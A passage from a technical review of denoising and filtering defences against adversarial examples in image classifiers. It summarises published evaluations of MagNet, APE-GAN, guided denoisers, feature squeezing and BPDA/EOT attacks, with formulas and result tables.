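MSE is the mean squared error, ḡ(x) is the average of the eight outputs, and α, set to 0.2, controls how much difference to encourage. An attack computed on one autoencoder cut accuracy to zero when the defender used that autoencoder, but accuracy stayed above 90% when the defender used any of the other seven. When the defender chose one of the eight at random, accuracy averaged about 81%.

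That 81% is what guessing alone would produce. The attacker picks the wrong autoencoder seven times out of eight, and seven eighths of 92.6%, the typical accuracy after a wrong guess, is 81%. So the defence depended entirely on attacks failing to transfer from one autoencoder to another, and the test made transfer unlikely. Each attack targeted a single autoencoder and stopped as soon as the label flipped, without adding a margin of confidence in the wrong label. Meng and Chen had removed the detectors because the standard Carlini-Wagner attack could handle only one network at a time. They left out the margin because, without detectors, it would have been unfair to use the large perturbations that detectors are there to catch.

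### Attacking a copy

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted MagNet's grey-box rules, which hide only the weights of the defender's autoencoders. An attacker can still train autoencoders of the same design. Carlini and Wagner trained 32, all different from the defender's 16, and searched for pictures that would defeat all 32 at once:

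minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ hⱼ(x′) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

The first sum covers the reformers. Each hⱼ is the usual Carlini-Wagner comparison of logits, computed after reformer j has processed the picture, and it falls until the target label's logit leads by 1. The second sum covers the detectors. Dⱼ is detector j's score and τⱼ is its threshold, so the term is zero once that detector accepts the picture. The attack adjusts c and d by repeated search.

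They also made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of normal pictures instead of 0.1%, so a picture that passed them was likely to pass MagNet's as well.

| Dataset | Success rate against MagNet | Mean ℓ2 distortion, no defence | Mean ℓ2 distortion, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. MagNet forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, the change rose from about 1.4 to 2.1 grey levels per value, which is still within the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack and expected tuning to reduce the distortion further.

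The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another that does the same job. Autoencoders with the same design and training images tend to make similar corrections, even if their weights are quite different. An attack on one autoencoder may exploit a weakness peculiar to it or one common to all of them. Attacking 32 together makes the peculiar weaknesses much less useful, and the margin allows for some of the remaining differences. The comparison with cryptography fails because attacking the wrong autoencoder can reveal a great deal about how to attack the right one, while decrypting a message with the wrong key should reveal nothing about the message.

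Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims security against an attacker without the weights should test the defence with attacks computed on a copy of it. Many papers instead computed attacks on the undefended classifier, which tests the defence against a much weaker attacker.

Some attackers don't need to know that MagNet is in use. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* tested an elastic-net attack, which adds β‖δ‖₁ to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The ℓ1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, and β sets its weight. At each step, the attack restores any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value, and moves every other pixel back towards its original value by β. This concentrates the perturbation in the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

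The experimenters computed these elastic-net attacks on an undefended classifier. About 90% of the attacked MNIST pictures and 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures got past MagNet, compared with at most 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. The elastic-net perturbations were larger in the ℓ2 norm, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Carlini-Wagner attack never exceeded 10% on MNIST, however large a margin the experimenters set. They had trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce Meng and Chen's best results, so the exact percentages may overstate the weakness. Still, MagNet's original tests did not reveal this failure, even though they covered several attacks and three norms (ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞).

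### A denoiser that makes the picture worse

APE-GAN, another defence from 2017, trained its denoiser differently, as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network produces pictures and a second learns to tell them from real ones, while the first learns to make that harder. In APE-GAN, the first network receives a picture attacked with FGSM and is trained to return one that looks clean.

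Carlini and Wagner hadn't planned to test APE-GAN but included it because it was similar to MagNet. They ran their standard ℓ2 attack on the denoiser and classifier together, with no other changes, and it succeeded every time. Mean distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

The denoiser moved the attacked pictures about a third further from the originals, raising their mean distortion from 4.3 to 5.8. Faint lines that the attack had added were more visible after denoising.

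This measurement supports one possible explanation for Gu and Rigazio's result, that a denoiser can amplify a perturbation chosen with the denoiser in mind. A learned denoiser adds what it was trained to treat as missing. If an attacker can make a digit look slightly more like a damaged version of another digit, the denoiser may complete the change.

### The guided denoiser

To stop the classifier from amplifying what a denoiser leaves behind, Liao and colleagues built the high-level representation guided denoiser, which they trained to minimise

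‖f_l(g(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁

where x′ is the attacked picture, x is the clean one and f_l is the classifier's response at layer l. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the three versions. One compares the features in the last convolutional layer and another compares the logits. The third uses the classification loss itself, so it needs labelled pictures, which the first two don't.

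Liao and colleagues trained on 30,000 ImageNet photographs and 210,000 attacked copies, made using FGSM and an iterated version of it with perturbation limits of 1 to 16 grey levels. Under attacks computed on the undefended classifier with a limit of 16, the denoiser trained on pixel error scored 13.8%. The same network trained on logits scored 69.2% and lost only half a point of clean accuracy. An adversarially trained classifier scored 58.0%.

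The guided denoiser also worked well with a classifier it had not been trained with and on image classes it had not seen. With the new classifier, a ResNet, it scored 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained for that ResNet. When Liao and colleagues trained it on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, it scored 65.7%.

The denoiser that Liao and colleagues studied left pictures with more pixel error than they had before, so it wasn't really removing noise. They found that it cancelled part of the attack but also added changes of its own that made the picture easier to classify. They called it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

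Their entry came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition run by Google Brain. The organisers tested every defence on 5,000 images, using the other teams' 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks. The winning entry scored 0.953 and the runner-up 0.924. The entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, but two of the classifiers had also been adversarially trained, so the result was not due to the denoisers alone.

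None of these evaluations used an adaptive attack. The competing attackers had no access to the defences and didn't know which one they would face. Liao and colleagues did report "white-box" results, but they computed these attacks from the gradients of the classifier alone and conceded in a footnote that the correct term would be "oblivious".

Two teams soon ran the missing test, a white-box attack on the denoiser and classifier together. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato et al. (2018) first reproduced the original evaluation on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, and the defended classifier scored 75%. When they ran PGD on the combined system with the same budget, it scored 0%. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) also got 0%, at 4/255, and could make the system return any label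 they chose for every image they attacked. Standard PGD worked without modification because the denoiser is differentiable and contains no randomness.

Uesato and colleagues call this kind of gap "obscurity", meaning the difference between a model's true worst-case loss and its loss under the attack that the experimenters used. For the guided denoiser, the gap was 75 percentage points, which was all of its apparent robustness. They recommend checking whether an evaluation would have found adversarial examples if they existed. Evaluations that rely on attacks computed on an undefended classifier fail this check.

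An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did much better in a similar check. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD at 8/255 and 51% under a second attack that used no gradients. The second attack therefore didn't reveal any hidden weaknesses in the network, though it may still have some.

Liao and colleagues cared more about black-box attacks, which they considered more likely in practice, and Uesato and colleagues agree that the denoiser was real progress against them. Athalye and Carlini are more sceptical because, in their experience, defences that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box tests too.

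MagNet's failure supports them. But both attacks on the guided denoiser used its actual weights, so they don't show how well it would resist an attacker who had to train a copy. The competition result is still good evidence, but only about attackers who know nothing about the defence.

### Cascaded autoencoders

Sahay and colleagues put two autoencoders in a row. The first removes the perturbation, and the second compresses the digit from 784 numbers to a much shorter code. The classifier receives only the code, so it has to be a smaller network trained on these codes. They hoped compression would discard kinds of perturbation that were absent from the first autoencoder's training data.

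The tests used FGSM on MNIST and averaged accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.5. When the attacker used a classifier of the same design as the defender's, accuracy was 13.8% with no defence, 95.6% with the denoising autoencoder alone and 96.3% with the cascade, which used a code of 80 numbers. Most of the benefit therefore came from the denoiser. Under the ℓ2 version of the attack, the cascade was no better than the denoiser alone.

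When the attacker used a classifier of a different design, accuracy with the cascade was only 79.9%, so the less informed attacker did more damage. This is probably because the defenders had trained the autoencoder on attacks computed with a classifier of their own design, so it hadn't learned to remove the patterns left by attacks from another design.

In 2018 the group did not test an attacker who knew about the autoencoders because they considered one too unlikely. They tested one three years later in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2021), which evaluated the cascade on CIFAR-10. They also tried a shorter version that feeds the denoiser's internal code to the classifier. The table gives accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

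| Defence | No attack | Attack on the original classifier | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 88.6% | 87.8% | 7.4% |
| Cascade | 84.7% | 84.3% | 9.0% |
| Denoiser's internal code | 83.3% | 82.8% | 9.8% |

Attacking the original classifier reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point with each defence, but attacking the whole defended system left it almost as inaccurate as the undefended classifier. Mahfuz and colleagues state that each of their defences, used alone, fails when the attacker knows about it.

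The Carlini-Wagner figures make the defences look slightly worse than they were. The attack has no fixed budget, so a low score doesn't show that the perturbations it found were small. Under PGD attacks that took the defences into account, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 (half the usual size), accuracy was 39.5% for the undefended classifier, 57.0% for the denoising autoencoder and 62.0% for the cascade. The denoisers therefore gave some protection against very small perturbations, though accuracy was far below the 85.9% and 83.9% they scored against an attacker unaware of them.

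Mahfuz and colleagues also noticed that their adaptive attacks worked mainly against the defence they targeted. A Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the denoising autoencoder cut accuracy with that defence to 7.4%, but the original classifier, with no defence, still had 89.8% accuracy on the same images. They propose keeping a collection of defences and choosing one at random for each test, with no defence as one of the options.

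An attacker can respond by attacking several defences at once. Mahfuz and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, by averaging the gradients. A joint attack on the bare classifier and the denoising autoencoder left them with accuracies of 45.8% and 48.1%, compared with 6.6% and 11.1% when each was attacked alone. This is encouraging for the defender, but the attack was fairly weak. It took at most 400 steps and required no margin, while Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet took 10,000 steps and required one. MagNet's eight autoencoders had also looked safe under an attack with no margin.

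### Sparse codes and noisier training

Bakhti, Fezza and colleagues (2019) used a sparse denoising autoencoder in *DDSA*, one whose training pushes most of the numbers in its code towards zero. They report high robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks. As with the guided denoiser, the white-box claim depends on whether the attacker's gradient passed through the autoencoder.

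In *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions*, Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, with an added ℓ∞ budget, on the complete system, including the autoencoder. They tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of Belgian traffic signs. Denoising autoencoders generally held up better than autoencoders trained only to copy their input, and stronger noise in training gave more robust systems. A penalty on the sensitivity of the code, like the one Gu and Rigazio borrowed, helped in a few cases but had no effect or did harm in others.

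This fits the theory that training on noise makes a denoiser less sensitive around clean pictures. The result is modest, though, because it shows only that some kinds of autoencoder did better than others on easy datasets, against an attack that ran for just 100 steps. Hlihor and colleagues list the simple datasets and the single type of attack as limitations.

### Newer denoisers and other kinds of data

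Researchers are still proposing learned denoisers as defences, often for tasks other than labelling photographs. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) applies a denoising autoencoder to systems that locate objects in a scene, and *Trans-defense* (2025) replaces the autoencoder with a transformer that works on pixels and frequencies.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) protects classifiers that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. Its denoiser learns to predict clean signals, much as a diffusion model does, but runs directly on the incoming signal without adding noise first. The defence uses one fixed setting, chosen without information about the attack. Its advantage over adversarial training is greatest for types of attack that the adversarial training had not included. This is useful,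 but it doesn't show that the defence would withstand adaptive attacks. MagNet also did well against attacks it had never seen, but only when they weren't computed through its autoencoders.

In network security, classifiers separate malicious traffic from ordinary traffic, and adversarial perturbations disguise the malicious traffic. The survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) cites work in which denoising autoencoders raised detection accuracy by up to 45% under adversarial conditions. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders also cut error rates by more than 90 points under adversarial conditions, so a gain of this kind is weak evidence of security unless the attack took the denoiser into account.

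*Development of an Adapter for Analyzing and Protecting Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses an autoencoder only as a detector. The autoencoder learns to reproduce ordinary traffic, and the system flags traffic that the autoencoder reproduces badly, as MagNet's first kind of detector did with pictures. According to the paper, network traffic has many parameters, which attackers can adjust until malicious requests pass as normal. An attacker who knew about the detector could also keep the reconstruction error low, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet.

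## How can a filter without a useful gradient be attacked?

An attacker can approximate the filter's gradient. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real filter on each trial picture but uses the gradient of a simpler function. If the filter makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. In 2018, these two methods reduced the accuracy of several published filter defences to 0%. An attacker who can't compute gradients can still query the system and learn from its outputs.

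### Why the gradient disappears

Consider a picture with a single pixel. The filter g rounds the pixel's value to the nearest 0.1. The classifier computes the score f(z) = z − 0.5 and returns "dark" if the score is negative and "light" otherwise. A pixel of 0.42 rounds to 0.4, so the system returns "dark". By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is

f′(g(x)) · g′(x) = 1 × 0 = 0

The slope of g is zero because 0.41 and 0.43 also round to 0.4. FGSM and PGD change a pixel's value in the direction of the gradient's sign, so they leave it unchanged when the gradient is zero.

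Reducing a picture's colour depth rounds every pixel in this way, and JPEG compression rounds the coefficients of each block. BM3D has a nonzero gradient, but it is incomplete because it leaves out how changing the picture could change which blocks and coefficients BM3D selects.

Athalye and colleagues call a defence's gradients obfuscated when its design prevents gradient-based attacks from working properly. They distinguish three causes:

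- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because of a step such as rounding.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a network that repeatedly processes its own output.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose inventors claimed white-box robustness but had not proved it mathematically. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

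Obfuscating the gradient makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. In the one-pixel system, 0.47 rounds to 0.5 and gets the label "light", whether or not an attacker can find it by following a gradient. Rounding has only lowered the threshold for that label from 0.5 to 0.45. An attacker starting from 0.42 now needs a change of only 0.03, compared with 0.08 without the filter. If the classifier's threshold had been 0.52, rounding would have raised it to 0.55 and made the attack slightly harder. Rounding can move the threshold by up to half a rounding step in either direction.

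Coarser rounding lets small pixel changes have larger effects. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of a filter that turns every pixel black or white, with a cut-off at 0.5. An attacker can set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, so that people see a uniform grey square but the classifier receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

### Borrowing a gradient

For a picture with many pixels, the gradient through a filter has the same form as the gradient through an autoencoder: the classifier's gradient at the filtered picture, multiplied by the filter's Jacobian J_g. An attacker with the classifier's weights can always compute the classifier's gradient, so only the Jacobian causes trouble. But a filter placed in front of an existing classifier has to return something close to the original picture, so g(x) ≈ x. BPDA in its simplest form therefore treats the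 filter as the identity function, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x)

At each step, the attacker filters the current picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered version, and uses that gradient to change the unfiltered picture.

In the one-pixel example, the borrowed slope is 1, so the attack makes the pixel brighter. In steps of 0.025, it raises the pixel from 0.42 to 0.445, which still rounds to 0.4, and then to 0.47, which rounds to 0.5 and flips the label.

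The borrowed slope of 1 works even though the true slope at 0.42 is 0, because the condition g(x) ≈ x constrains how the output changes over larger distances, though it barely constrains the slope at a point. If the filter never changes a value by more than r, then raising the input by d raises the output by between d − 2r and d + 2r. When d is much larger than r, the output therefore changes by nearly the same amount as the input. Over shorter distances, the borrowed gradient is only a reasonable guess.

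Athalye and colleagues found that individual BPDA steps are often slightly wrong but that enough of them still lead to an adversarial example, so BPDA tends to need more steps than an attack on a differentiable network. They also found that the real filter has to run in the forward direction. Using the stand-in in both directions made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another, because the attack was then optimised against a different system from the one it was meant to fool.

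### Choosing a better stand-in

In its general form, BPDA uses any differentiable function s that behaves like the filter:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ J_s(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x)

The choice of the stand-in s can decide whether the attack works. Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring pixels a and b with their average, and the attacker wants to raise the score 3z₁ − z₂. The classifier's gradient is (3, −1). With the identity as the stand-in, the attacker raises a and lowers b by the same amount, so the average and the score don't change. But the score after filtering equals a + b, so the true gradient is (1, 1), and raising both pixels by ε raises the score by 2ε. A failed attack with the identity is therefore weak evidence that a smoothing filter is secure.

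An attacker can often do better than using the identity as a stand-in for the filter. A blur is differentiable, so it needs no stand-in. For BM3D, the attacker could freeze the chosen groups and surviving coefficients and differentiate what remains. The attacker could also train a neural network s to imitate the filter g by minimising ‖s(x) − g(x)‖² over many pictures. This is the training loop of a denoising autoencoder with the filter's output as the target. Training pairs are easy to produce because the attacker can run a public filter at will, but a network that closely matches the filter's outputs may still have rather different gradients.

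Athalye and colleagues designed a stand-in by hand to attack thermometer encoding, a defence that writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a fixed brightness, and the stand-in replaces the jump with a ramp. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the defenders' own attack had left 50% accuracy, and BPDA left 0%. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had appeared to give 80%. BPDA reduced that to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. Adding the encoding therefore made adversarial training less robust, probably because the network trained against the defenders' weaker attack.

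Some filters that look complicated have a useful gradient. The bilateral filter averages nearby pixels, giving less weight to those that are far away or very different in brightness, so it smooths flat areas and keeps edges sharp. Its weights are smooth functions of the pixel values. In *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, Ratzlaff and Li (2018) built it into a network as a differentiable layer so that attacks could use its gradient. Against attackers unaware of the filter, it restored the classifier's original label for at least 94% of attacked ImageNet pictures. That figure is optimistic because they tuned the filter by hand according to the attack. They accept that a denoiser alone can't stop the strongest white-box attacks. Non-local means also has a gradient because its weights are smooth.

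### Averaging over a random filter

Some filters make random choices, such as which pixels to drop. A gradient computed on one run is correct for that run's choices, but the defender's next run will make different ones. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by attacking the average loss over the random choices t:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

The attacker runs the filter several times at each step and averages the gradients. For one randomised network, Athalye and colleagues found that ten runs per step were enough.

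They also used EOT against a defence that randomly resizes each picture and randomly pads it with zeros. Its inventors had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0% at 8/255, even when an attack counted as successful only if the system misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

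Averaging gradients over many runs doesn't fix the zero gradient that rounding causes. Suppose the one-pixel filter adds a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 before it rounds. At 0.42 it returns 0.4 four times out of five and 0.5 otherwise, so its average output is 0.42. The average output also equals the input at other values, which gives it a slope of 1. But each run still has a slope of 0, so the average of the slopes is also 0. The attacker has to use BPDA within each run and then average the results. The noise helps the attacker here, because the filter's average output now matches the identity function exactly.

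### Total variation, quilting and pixel deflection

Guo and colleagues tested five filters in front of ImageNet classifiers. Three were ordinary image operations: cropping and rescaling, reducing colour depth, and JPEG compression. The other two are more elaborate:

- **Total variation minimisation** drops random pixels and fills in the picture again, favouring a result with few abrupt changes.
- **Image quilting** rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, cutting the overlaps so that the seams don't show.

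Guo and colleagues found that the best of these defences kept more than 60% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. They credited much of this to the attacker not knowing the filter's random choices.

Athalye and colleagues matched the attack to each filter. They used EOT for cropping and rescaling, BPDA with the identity for colour depth and JPEG, and both methods together for total variation and quilting. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the classifier gave every picture the wrong label the attackers had chosen for it. Guo and colleagues told Athalye's group that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't fully know how it works.

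The perturbations were very small. The summary table gives an ℓ2 budget of 0.005, averaged per pixel, while the text gives 0.01 in Guo and colleagues' units, which divide the size of the change by the size of the picture. For a picture with a typical brightness of 0.5 these are the same, a change of about 1.3 grey levels per value. (The text also mentions a root-mean-square change of 0.05, which is probably a slip.)

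*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) combined random damage with a denoiser more like BM3D. The defence replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbours, then removes the resulting speckle by soft thresholding in a wavelet transform. The paper argued that most attacks ignore what a picture shows, so the defence replaces fewer pixels in the regions that matter most to the classifier.

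Athalye and Carlini needed BPDA only for the pixel-swapping step, which isn't differentiable. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255, which was stricter than the one in the original evaluation. For 97% of images, they could also make the classifier output a label of their choice in at least nine runs out of ten. Wavelet denoising, which removes weak coefficients much as BM3D does but without the grouping, therefore did not prevent the attack.

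### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues tested three simple filters, which they called squeezers. One rounds colours to fewer levels, one replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and one is non-local means, the most similar to BM3D. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the filters. The last column averages eleven attacks, and "iterated FGSM" was limited to perturbations of about 2/255.

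| Filter | No attack | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | All eleven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 15% | 8% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 16 levels per colour | 93.1% | 21% | 29% | 84% | 44.8% |
| Median, 2×2 pixels | 89.3% | 38% | 56% | 87% | 77.3% |
| Non-local means | 91.2% | 27% | 46% | 84% | 53.0% |

The filters did best against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, so a slight alteration can undo it. They did much worse against cruder attacks that left larger perturbations. Non-local means also did badly against two kinds of attack that change a few pixels drastically, scoring 11% against one and 32% to 44% against the other, probably because a patch containing an altered pixel matches few others.

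Xu and colleagues proposed using these filters in a detector, and didn't recommend any of them as a defence by itself. Like one of MagNet's detectors, it rejects a picture if any of the filters changes the classifier's probabilities too much. With the limit set to reject about 5% of normal pictures, it caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attackers were again unaware of the detector.

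In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked the filters and an early version of the detector with full knowledge of both. The attacks succeeded on every picture. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the changes the attacks needed.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter (3×3 on MNIST, 2×2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (2 levels on MNIST, 8 on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
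| Detector using rounding and a 2×2 median | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave no protection. It has a usable gradient because its output equals one of its input pixels, so the slope is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the rest. Larger windows made the attack easier, and a 5×5 median filter on MNIST reduced the change needed for the attack to succeed to 0.612.

Rounding looks much stronger, partly because the attack on it was weak. He et al. ran their optimiser on the classifier without the rounding step, restarting several times from random points, and checked after each step whether the rounded picture happened to fool the classifier. BPDA instead computes each gradient at the rounded picture, so it accounts for the filter's effect.

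The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the figure for rounding is too high. A picture that gets past the detector must receive nearly the same wrong prediction with and without rounding, so it almost always defeats rounding alone too. Yet the attack on the detector needed a smaller change than the attack on rounding, because it could also use the gradient of the median filter and found examples that the other attack had missed.

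He et al. also searched directly over rounded images. They used Gumbel-Softmax reparameterisation, which gives each pixel a probability for each permitted level and adjusts those probabilities, which vary smoothly even though the levels don't. The attack succeeded on every MNIST digit, but with two levels it needed a change of 7.49, nearly twice that of the simpler method.

Xu and colleagues replied with a stricter detector and a more accurate MNIST classifier. The attack by He and colleagues then succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong label would do, but many of the resulting images no longer looked like ordinary digits. When Xu and colleagues clipped every pixel's change to 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. But the attack minimised ℓ2 distance and did not account for that limit. An attack designed for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 could have spread its changes differently, so the 1% is weak evidence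 of robustness at that budget.

They also made the black-and-white cut-off random, which reduced the unrestricted attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. Attacking cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, a small version of EOT, raised it to 46.5%, with larger changes to the images. They tried all this only on MNIST because they had no differentiable version of non-local means for the attack to use.

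Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested the CIFAR-10 detector that includes non-local means. They computed stronger versions of ordinary attacks on the undefended classifier. Raising the Carlini-Wagner margin κ from 10 to 50 raised the share of pictures that fooled the system from 32% to 96%, and iterated FGSM reached 100% with a budget of 0.07. These attacks required no knowledge of the filters, but they needed larger changes to the pictures. A budget of 0.07 is about 18 grey levels, more than twice the usual 8, and the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack made an average ℓ2 change of 1.4, nearly three times the usual budget. The test shows that the original evaluation used attacks that were too weak, but it doesn't show how non-local means would do against BPDA at 8/255.

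### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker can avoid the filter's gradient entirely by treating denoiser and classifier as one box and watching how its output changes. The simplest method estimates each slope from two queries:

∂L/∂xⱼ ≈ [ L(x + h·eⱼ) − L(x − h·eⱼ) ] / 2h

Here L(x) is the loss of the whole system, which the attacker can work out from the probabilities the system returns, and eⱼ picks out pixel value j. If the filter rounds, h must be large enough for the two queries to fall on either side of a jump in the filter's output. In the one-pixel example, with the score in place of the loss, h = 0.01 compares 0.43 with 0.41. Both round to 0.4, so the estimate is zero. With h = 0.05, the attacker compares 0.47 with 0.37, which round to 0.5 and 0.4. The estimate is then 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is the slope that BPDA assumes.

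This method is expensive. One gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, takes 6,144 queries, and one for an ordinary ImageNet picture takes about 300,000. Practical attacks change all the pixels at once in a random pattern v of +1s and −1s and average over many patterns:

∇ₓL ≈ average of v · [ L(x + h·v) − L(x − h·v) ] / 2h

Each pattern requires two queries, whatever the size of the picture, but the gradient estimate is noisy. Uesato and colleagues used this method in their gradient-free attack on an adversarially trained network. If the system returns only a label, an attacker can start from a picture that the system already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original, keeping each move that leaves the label wrong.

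A filter can slow query-based attacks, because queries that differ only in details it removes get the same answer. The slowdown also gives the defender a chance to notice thousands of nearly identical images. Neither effect depends on whether the filter is differentiable, so a missing gradient gives no protection against these attacks.

### Filters designed to resist BPDA

BPDA needs a good differentiable approximation of the filter, and some defenders have tried to make one hard to find. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, preprocess each image with an adversarial attack instead of a denoiser. This preprocessing step, g, starts from a random point and searches for a perturbation that fools a second, smaller network, changing pixels by up to 0.2. They train the main classifier on the resulting images. BPDA still found adversarial examples when g took one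 or two steps, but almost none when it took more than four, because each step needs its own approximation and the errors build up.

In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) set out to break the assumption that g(x) ≈ x. They argued that a filter can distort the picture a good deal as long as it preserves the label. They combined compression with a step that randomly drops and displaces pixels, and reported that fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT. But they tested only targeted attacks, which are harder because they have to produce a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label.

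Both results come from the defenders' own tests and show only that particular stand-ins failed. Little in either design applies to BM3D, which makes two passes rather than a long series of steps and is designed to return a picture close to the original.

### How close to the identity are real filters?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared simple filters with diffusion-based denoisers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). Their maps of how each one changes a clean picture, published in July 2026, show that a mean filter, a Gaussian filter and JPEG compression left its structure largely intact, while the diffusion denoisers made stronger, patterned changes. They conclude that the identity function is a fair stand-in for the simple filters but a poor one for the diffusion denoisers.

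They also randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 16 grey levels and recorded how the denoised output changed. Few pixels returned to their original values. More often, the denoiser shifted a pixel in the same direction whether the noise had raised or lowered it, so it smoothed the perturbation without reversing it.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at 4/255 on 500 ImageNet-style pictures. "Ordinary PGD" attacked the classifier alone. For the last two columns, the attackers made adversarial pictures against a small diffusion denoiser called DDIM, then tried them on each defence. SSNI, like DiffPure, uses a diffusion model.

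| Denoiser | Ordinary PGD | BPDA with EOT | Real gradient of DDIM, with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian filter | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The pattern mostly fits the explanation, although BPDA did better against SSNI than against JPEG. But the BPDA column is indirect evidence, because the attack never ran on the mean filter, the Gaussian filter or JPEG. For these filters, the column measures how well images made to attack DDIM transfer. A low score for DiffPure could mean that the identity is a poor approximation, that the images transferred badly, or both. All five scores came from the same identity gradient, computed with DDIM in the forward pass.

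In another test, Wang and colleagues attacked the mean filter directly, using its true gradient. Every attack succeeded at 4/255, and 99.8% of those made for the Gaussian filter also succeeded against the mean filter. Attacks made for the mean filter succeeded only 35.8% of the time against JPEG and 7.4% against DiffPure, so an attacker who guesses the wrong kind of denoiser can fail most of the time.

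## How well has BM3D been tested as a defence?

BM3D has had little testing as a defence. The fullest published test, from 2021, reports high accuracy even against an attacker who knows about the filter, but the attack was too weak to support that result. Nobody appears to have published a re-evaluation. A 2023 experiment found that images made to fool a neural denoiser barely affect BM3D, but it did not test images made to fool BM3D itself.

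As late as 2021, Huang and colleagues called BM3D the classical example of filtering and wrote that the effect of such advanced denoising on adversarial attacks was still unknown.

### A filter that adjusts to the picture

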